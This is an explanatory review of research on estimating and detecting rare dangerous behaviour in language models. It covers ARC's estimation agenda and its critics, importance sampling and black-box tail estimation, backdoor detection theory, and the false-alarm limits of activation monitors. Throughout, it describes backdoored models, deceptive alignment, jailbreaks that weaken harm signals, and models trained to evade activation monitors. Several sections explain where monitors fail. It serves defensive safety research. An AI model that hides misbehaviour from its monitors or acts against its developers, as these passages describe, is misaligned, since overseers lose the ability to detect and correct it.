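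In this model, the mechanism's frequency can be computed from the third and fourth cumulants. The fourth divided by the third is 8, the strength of the mechanism, and dividing the third by $8^3$ gives its frequency. But the background must be known very precisely. In the example with random signs, the leftover skewness of 0.016 is already about 30 times the mechanism's third cumulant.

The Alignment Research Center does not expect cumulant propagation to work on a two-layer network whose second layer has been trained, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. Wu and colleagues propose separating the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part, which the expansion can handle, but they leave the details to future work.

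### Competing with sampling

The proposal belongs to a broader research programme based on what ARC calls the matching sampling principle. In simplified form, it is the conjecture that for every type of network there is an estimator $G$ that does at least as well as sampling, provided it gets a short explanation $\pi$ of the network's structure. In the time needed to run $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, its squared error should satisfy

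$$\big(G - \mathbb{E}[M]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\operatorname{Var}[M]$$

which is the error of averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. The full version requires this only on average over many questions about the same network, since otherwise $\pi$ could simply contain the answer.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, its estimates can never rely on the assumption that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose a function of $n$ bits outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, and all we know about its structure is a rough argument that its average is 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^n$, because the 100 results don't change its estimate of 0 for the other inputs. This makes sense for a model that may behave well only in tests, though it is an odd way to estimate an average.

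The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to find the explanation by following the network's training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, describes recording each piece of structure as it enters the weights and passing it to the estimator. For a network with a backdoor, the explanation would presumably have to describe how the backdoor works. The rest of the network might then look random enough to handle with cumulants.

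According to the account, ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag". Even if the plan works, recording structure could take as much compute as the training itself. The approach would also be of limited use to an auditor who downloads a finished model without a record of its training.

### Objections from a former ARC researcher

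David Matolcsi worked on this agenda at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and later published a critique of it, which ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends. *Low Probability Estimation*, by Matolcsi, first argues that some of the necessary information isn't in the model. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is $8 \times 10^{-12}$. If they tend to appear in the same prompts, the probability could be as high as $2 \times 10^{-4}$, 25 million times larger. The correlation depends on the people writing the prompts, so analysis of the weights can't be relied on to reveal it.

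According to Matolcsi, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) replies that the estimate only has to be as good as what the model "knows". Matolcsi spent a year at ARC and says he still can't explain what this means. ARC's more recent account is clearer. It allows investigators to learn about the input distribution from samples, because natural data hasn't been optimised to fool anyone, whereas training may have optimised the model to do so. This seems right in principle, but learning how often three rare properties coincide still takes a great many samples or a good model of how they depend on each other.

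Another objection is that some triggers will realistically never appear in a test distribution. A model might misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Any distribution testers can build gives the correct factors a negligible probability, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be negligible. Training the model to reduce such a small estimate would probably not remove the behaviour. Matolcsi writes that ARC accepts this point and expects to need more sophisticated methods.

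He also called the evidence so far negative for ARC's approach, since quadratic logit decomposition had performed worse than importance sampling. This criticism is now weaker, because the reanalysis by Parulekar and Liu makes the ranking less clear and cumulant propagation has since outperformed sampling by a wide margin on random networks. Neither result addresses his objections about real inputs and hidden triggers.

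### Extrapolating from outputs

Other methods work with a model's outputs and don't try to explain its internals. In 2025, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used extreme value theory to forecast rare behaviour. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, the forecast starts from the probability that a given query produces the behaviour if one asks it repeatedly. It then uses the riskiest queries in a small evaluation to predict the risk over the far larger number of queries in deployment.

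For example, suppose that one query in 10 has a risk above $10^{-6}$, one in 100 a risk above $10^{-5}$, and one in 1,000 a risk above $10^{-4}$. If the pattern continues, one query in a million will produce the behaviour more than 10% of the time. An evaluation of 1,000 queries could therefore be used to forecast behaviour that is very unlikely to occur during the evaluation. But the forecast assumes that the riskiest queries in deployment belong to the same tail as those in the evaluation. A backdoor with an arbitrary password breaks this assumption, because queries without the password may show no increase in risk.

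Measuring the risk of each query by asking it thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows why a single reply to each query isn't enough. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five models without any jailbreak and counted how many requests produced at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One reply, most likely token each time | 10,000 random replies |
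|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column depends heavily on the language model that judges the replies. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of safe requests would appear to produce at least one harmful reply.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of replies they need to sample. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a steering vector to its activations. This vector is the average activation on unsafe examples minus the average on safe ones. They then sample replies from the unsafe version and weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. A harmful reply with a probability of $10^{-5}$ in the original and $10^{-2}$ in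 the unsafe version therefore counts as a thousandth of a reply.

The method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$. It also worked for sycophancy and hallucinations. Harmless rewording of a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so the estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of another. However, Angell and colleagues found that they could predict average and worst-case risk on unseen requests by applying extreme value theory to these estimates.

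A steering vector needs examples of the behaviour, so the investigator must know roughly what to look for. The investigator also needs access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that needs only prompts and replies. RareTrap draws short lists of Gaussian numbers and turns each list into a prompt, using a fixed rule based on how a second language model represents tokens. It scores the replies for severity, keeps the prompts with the worst replies, varies them slightly and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps a tenth of the prompts, and a fifth of the final set crosses the severity threshold, the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.2 = 0.0002$.

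The tests covered two costly but fairly harmless behaviours, extremely long replies and endless repetition. RareTrap induced severe cases of such behaviour in all 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and could estimate probabilities with as few as 200 queries. But changing the second model changes the prompts and therefore the probabilities. Eshra and colleagues warn that the figures don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment, though they are useful for comparing models under the same conditions.

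RareTrap also relies on severity increasing gradually, as it can when replies get longer step by step. If a backdoor produces normal replies until the whole trigger is present, the search has no gradual increase to follow. It might still work on backdoors that respond to part of their trigger, as some that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested did, provided the severity score measures the right behaviour.

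## Must a rare dangerous computation leave a usable trace?

A rare dangerous computation has to change a model's activations somehow, but the change need not be one that a monitor can use. The argument for relying on activation statistics needs five premises:

1. If a trigger changes the model's output, it also changes some activation.
2. The change is large in the statistic that the monitor computes.
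3. Harmless rare events don't produce similar changes.
4. The dangerous computation is rare in the data that define normal behaviour.
5. Nobody has shaped the model to hide the change.

The premise about outputs is true of every deterministic network, but the other four premises depend on the model, the data and the attacker, and each can be false.

### Different outputs need different activations

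Suppose we run a network on the same prompt with and without a trigger. The last layer computes the output from the previous layer's activations, so if the outputs differ, those activations must differ too. The same holds for any earlier layer that all the information has to pass through.

Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so the same activations can lead to a harmless reply in one run and a harmful one in another. In such cases, the activations differ only after the replies diverge.

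The premise is true but weak, because any two prompts produce different activations. A monitor has no trigger-free copy of each prompt for comparison, so it has to distinguish the trigger's effect from the variation among ordinary prompts. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that activations are a fixed function of the text the model has read. With unlimited computing power, a detector that read the same text could do at least as well as one that read the activations. Activations add no information to the text, but they are useful because the model has already done much of the computation that a text-only detector would have to do itself.

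ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives a reason to hope for a more distinctive change. Suppose a model predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. It normally predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will be there. If a robber swaps in a replica, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason, and its internal processing might show the difference. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to use such differences, but ARC had no adequate definition of the "normal reason" for a prediction, so the approach isn't guaranteed to work.

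### One large shift or a thousand small ones

Suppose a hidden mechanism moves the activation vector by a distance of 8, and each coordinate has a background standard deviation of 1. The whole shift could fall on one coordinate, or it could be split equally over 1,000 coordinates, each moving by only $8/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.25$.

For a mechanism that activates with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the excess kurtosis of each affected coordinate is about

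$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{8}{\sqrt{k}}\right)^4 = \frac{4096\,\varepsilon}{k^2}$$

where $k$ is the number of coordinates that share the shift. Spreading it over 1,000 coordinates therefore divides the kurtosis by a million. The table shows the result for a mechanism that activates on one input in a million, with independent Gaussian background noise.

| | One coordinate | 1,000 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
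| Shift in each affected coordinate | 8 | 0.25 |
| Excess kurtosis of each | 0.0041 | 0.0000000041 |
| Inputs needed for three standard errors | 13 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rise in squared Mahalanobis distance | 64 | 64 |
| Shift along the right direction | 8 | 8 |

Averaging the kurtosis of all 1,000 coordinates cuts the number of inputs needed by a factor of 1,000, but still leaves about 10¹⁶. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't depend on how the shift is spread across coordinates. But with 5,000 coordinates, background noise would limit its AUROC to about 0.67, even though the shift is obvious along the right direction.

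*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) examined how small language models represent harmful requests. In four chat models, removing a single direction and fitting a new detector to what remained reduced the average AUROC from well above 0.9 to 0.60. The signal was therefore highly concentrated, but its direction depended on the method used to summarise the activations. Taking each coordinate's largest value over the prompt gave a direction about 73° away from the one found at the last token.

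The harm direction was also almost at right angles to the direction in which harmless prompts varied most, so a search for high-variance directions would probably have missed it. Other signals are spread over more directions. For example, Boxo and colleagues could detect deception along many separate directions.

A computation can even produce a rare behaviour without a rare event in any of its individual parts. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes an example by Thomas Read that uses logical formulas. With 31 input bits, the original formula and the backdoored one disagree on a single input out of about two billion. Written in the obvious way, the backdoored formula has a part that is true on only one random input in a billion, which a monitor could flag. But in an equivalent formula, every gate receives each possible combination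 of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a monitor that checked each gate separately would find nothing rare. The example is artificial, but it disproves the general claim that a rare behaviour requires a rarely active component.

Averaging over a conversation can also dilute a signal. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. It worked well on extreme flattery, where many tokens were unlikely, but badly when an assistant lied about a failed function call, because the few unlikely tokens had little effect on the average.

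### Harmless rarities

Rare languages, odd file formats and unusual topics can all produce unusual activations. Feng and colleagues measured the effect for one language. They started with a guard model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe conversations, and set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. It detected 38.8% of conversations from seven kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from its training data. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 44.8%.

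They then translated harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard model by itself flagged none of them, but the combined monitor flagged 98.4%. If one conversation in 1,000 were in Swahili, a service with ten million conversations would get 9,840 false alarms from Swahili alone.

After the researchers added just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data, the monitor flagged only 7.6% and still detected as much misbehaviour as before. A few added examples can fix this kind of false alarm once somebody has noticed it and checked that the conversations are harmless. It is harder to anticipate every category that the reference data lack.

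Harmless features can also produce a stronger higher-order signal than a rare dangerous mechanism. Suppose one input in 1,000 is in a particular language, and this harmlessly shifts activations along some direction by eight standard deviations. The excess kurtosis along that direction is 3.6, almost 900 times the value for an equally strong mechanism that activates once in a million inputs. Single words, stock phrases and attention spikes also produce heavy tails in ordinary models.

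Comparing a suspect model with its base version removes many of these effects but not all. Zhong and Raghunathan measured the size of the activation difference in models with poisoned safety training. The poisoning produced large differences, but so did the safety training.

### Danger that looks normal

A dangerous disposition may be active much of the time. Suppose a model always chooses the action that best serves some long-term goal of its own. During testing, being helpful serves that goal best. Later, deceiving its developers might serve it better, but the model could reach both decisions in much the same way. If so, the reference data already contain the dangerous computation, and a detector would treat it as normal.

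ARC hopes to separate the two cases even when they involve the same parts of the model. In ordinary use, the model's answers would vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it turns against its developers, that decision would change. This distinction seems reasonable, but drawing it requires explaining what the model is doing, which kurtosis can't do. A search for high kurtosis would also miss a mechanism that is active on 30% of inputs.

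Successful attacks can also look more normal than failed ones. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, trained a score to recognise harmful requests from attention patterns in Llama 3.1 8B. They put 100 harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts, and 27 of these made the model produce harmful content. The score's AUROC for separating the successes from the failures was 0.220, far below chance. A filter using this score, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, would have blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones.

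One possible explanation is that a jailbreak works partly by weakening the features that mark a request as harmful. This was a supervised score, but an anomaly detector could have the same weakness. The activations contained the information this score missed, since a score trained on the attacks' actual outcomes reached an AUROC of 0.930.

### When someone has shaped the model

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no defender with realistic computing power can detect every backdoor by inspecting the model or observing how it processes the trigger. Training can also make a model evade an activation monitor without removing the behaviour the monitor should detect. Keenan and colleagues included this case in their tests.

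These are worst cases, so it is useful to know when detection *is* possible. Christiano and colleagues study this with a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$, which outputs 0 or 1.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function $f^*$. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
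4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which it is.

The defender can examine the function's full description. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could also choose two functions that differ only on the trigger, and the defender couldn't tell which was the original.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1/VC, where VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* says that for neural networks this dimension is similar to the number of parameters. For the defender to win that reliably on a model with eight billion parameters, the backdoor would therefore have to affect far fewer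 than one input in eight billion.

The winning strategy is to train new functions on samples of the suspect function's behaviour and compare their outputs with its output on the input in question. If most of the new functions give a different output, the input is probably the trigger. For example, if the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, a sample of a million inputs has at most a 0.1% chance of containing an affected one, and an optimal learning method would predict a new output wrongly at most 0.1% of the time.

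Although rarity makes kurtosis harder to measure, it helps the defender in this setting. The new functions behave like the original because their training samples miss the backdoor. The exact strategy takes exponential time, but faster approximations might work in practice.

There is also a case, decision trees, where a rare computation must leave an obvious trace. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the input bits are random. One input in $2^{20}$ reaches a given leaf at depth 20, so at most about 0.1% of inputs go that deep. If a backdoor affects no more than one input in a trillion, or about $2^{-40}$, then the trigger's depths in the original and backdoored trees must add up to at least 40. The trigger is random, so its depth in the original tree is almost certainly below 20, and its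 depth in the backdoored tree must then be above 20. The defender can therefore flag inputs that reach an unusually deep leaf.

This is the closest that theory comes to the hypothesis behind tail statistics, but Read's formula shows that the reasoning doesn't extend to every kind of computation. The game is also an imperfect model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can act against its developers later. The trigger there depends on the model's own reasoning rather than on chance, and new models trained in a similar way could develop the same problem. However, developers can observe the entire training process, which ARC suggests might make detection feasible even in the worst case.

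### What a certified detector guarantees

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, offer an actual guarantee for image classifiers. Their detector audits a finished model without needing the trigger.

1. Take one image from each class, add random noise to it many times, and record how often the model chooses each class.
2. Average these shares over all the images. The largest average is the model's score.
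3. Train a number of comparison models with the same architecture on a small set of clean images, and raise an alarm if the suspect model's score is higher than nearly all of theirs.

With four classes, a clean model that classifies every noisy image correctly scores 0.25. If a backdoor makes 30% of the noisy copies from the other three classes fall into the target class, the score rises to (1 + 3 × 0.3)/4 = 0.475.

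Detection is certain if the largest change $\Delta$ that the trigger makes to an image satisfies

$$\Delta < \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-s) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $s$ is the alarm threshold, $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution, and $\pi$ is the smallest share of noisy triggered copies that still reach the target class. With $\sigma = 1$ and $s = 0.4$, the limit is 1.9 when $\pi$ is 95% but 0.78 when it is 70%. The guarantee therefore covers triggers that change the image little and still work in the presence of noise.

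On small random patterns, the guarantee covered 40% to 98% of attacks, depending on the dataset. The detector caught 72% to 100%, with false positive rates of up to 10%. For a standard small-patch trigger on traffic signs, it caught 90% of attacks, but the guarantee covered only 15% because the patch changes the image too much. The detector couldn't detect WaNet, which warps each image slightly. Xiang and colleagues argue that adding noise to the inputs would disable such attacks anyway.

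The guarantee assumes one trigger and one target class. The limit on false positives also assumes that the comparison models tend to score at least as high as genuine clean models. Most importantly for activation monitors, the method uses only the classifier's outputs, so it doesn't show that any activation statistic will reveal a backdoor. The method also has no obvious equivalent for a language model whose trigger is a topic or a belief about the date.

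### Ten bad episodes in ten million

Even if all five premises hold, false alarms can make a monitor useless. Suppose a service handles ten million episodes, ten of them bad. A monitor with a 95% detection rate catches 9.5 bad episodes on average. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 100,000 normal ones, so only about one alarm in 10,500 is real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take a person more than 8,000 hours.

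The share of alarms that are real is the precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,\text{TPR}}{p\,\text{TPR} + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of episodes that are bad, TPR is the detection rate and FPR is the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.0095% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.095% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.94% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 8.7% |
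| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 | 49% |

For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to be about one in a million. The rate for each step has to be even lower. If an episode has 100 steps and an alarm at any step counts, a rate of one in a million per step can add up to one in 10,000 per episode.

Showing that a monitor meets such a target also takes a lot of data. A cautious method is to set the threshold at the highest score among $m$ normal episodes. Gao gives the number needed to guarantee a false positive rate of at most $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$:

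$$m \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

If a behaviour occurs in 5% of episodes, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including it at least once. If it occurs in one in a million, the same chance requires about three million episodes. Both figures assume that the episodes are independent and come from the same distribution as those in deployment. They don't guarantee that the monitor will detect the behaviour at either rate.

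### Why AUROC doesn't show the problem

AUROC compares a random bad episode with a random normal one, so it doesn't depend on how rare bad episodes are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed 11 evaluations of detectors that analyse records of AI agents' actions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data, and no evaluation varied this share.

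One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each real one. If its error rates stayed the same and one session in a million was an attack, about one alarm in 250,000 would be real. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) makes the general point that precision depends on the data a detector runs on, so it can't be carried over from a test set.

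AUROC also averages over all possible false positive rates, although only a tiny part of that range is usable. A detector that scores 95% of bad episodes above every normal one and scores the rest at random has an AUROC of 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. A detector that scores every bad episode above 99% of normal ones but below the top 1% has a higher AUROC of 0.99, yet it detects nothing at any false positive rate below 1%.

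Real detectors show this to a lesser degree. The methods that Llorente-Saguer trained on labelled examples had average AUROCs between 0.962 and 0.982, but their detection rates at 1% false positives ranged from 61% to 80%. A deployed safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 detected only 30%.

Gao found a more extreme case in tests of an AI agent that received malicious instructions through its tools. The agent attempted each task ten times, and a task counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of its safe attempts. One activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts, but it detected none of the 38 tasks that included an unsafe attempt when its threshold was set for 5% false alarms per task.

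### When normal behaviour changes

When a threshold is far out in the tail, its false positive rate is very sensitive to small changes in normal traffic. If normal scores are Gaussian, a false positive rate of one in a million corresponds to a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations. If the scores of normal episodes then rise by half a standard deviation, false alarms become about 11 times as common. At a threshold set for 1% false positives, the same shift makes false alarms about 3.4 times as common.

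Luo and colleagues found that thresholds tend to fail before rankings do. On a different collection of prompts, the AUROC of their score for harmful requests fell from 0.985 to 0.850, but a threshold calibrated on the original harmless prompts detected only 3% of the harmful ones. The best threshold for the new prompts would have detected 25%. In Gao's agent tests, thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%.

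New tools can also change which detectors work better. When fewer than about half of an agent's tool calls used tools from the training data, some detectors that Abbasi and colleagues had found better became the worse ones. None of the detectors they trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another.

An operator could test for drift and recalibrate when it appears, but drift tests also raise false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), one common test run on daily batches of fewer than 200 items raised an alarm on nearly all of 30 days, although nothing had changed. Correcting for repeated testing reduced false alarms from other tests but made them less sensitive to real drift.

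Recalibrating on recent traffic can also make the detector treat the dangerous behaviour as normal, because unchecked reference data may contain it.

### Monitoring as triage

A monitor that is too inaccurate to block episodes automatically can still help reviewers decide which ones to examine. Suppose they can read 1,000 of the ten million episodes. A random selection has about a 0.1% chance of including any of the ten bad ones. If a monitor places five of the bad episodes among its 1,000 highest scores, reviewers who read those 1,000 find five real cases, although the other 99.5% are harmless.

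A slower second detector could reduce the work further. Functional attribution, which checks how an input's loss responds to changes in the weights, took about 26 seconds per input on an eight-billion-parameter model. At that speed, one GPU would need over eight years for ten million episodes, but 30 days for the 100,000 that a first monitor flags at a 1% false positive rate. If the second detector had a false positive rate of 0.01% on those episodes, about ten false alarms would remain. This assumes the two detectors make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if both react to the same unfamiliar language or format.

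Confirmed cases are valuable because they provide labels, which anomaly detection lacks. Tyagi (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with one to ten examples of the behaviour to detect. The probes generally did better with many normal examples than with as few normal examples as positive ones. The five cases from the review could therefore be enough to train a probe for that behaviour and search the remaining episodes with it.

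Triage works best when each bad episode does limited harm, so that finding the first few helps prevent the rest. ARC makes a similar point about shutting down a model after an alarm and retraining it on the flagged episode. But in some high-stakes situations, even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or people might be unable to judge the episode.
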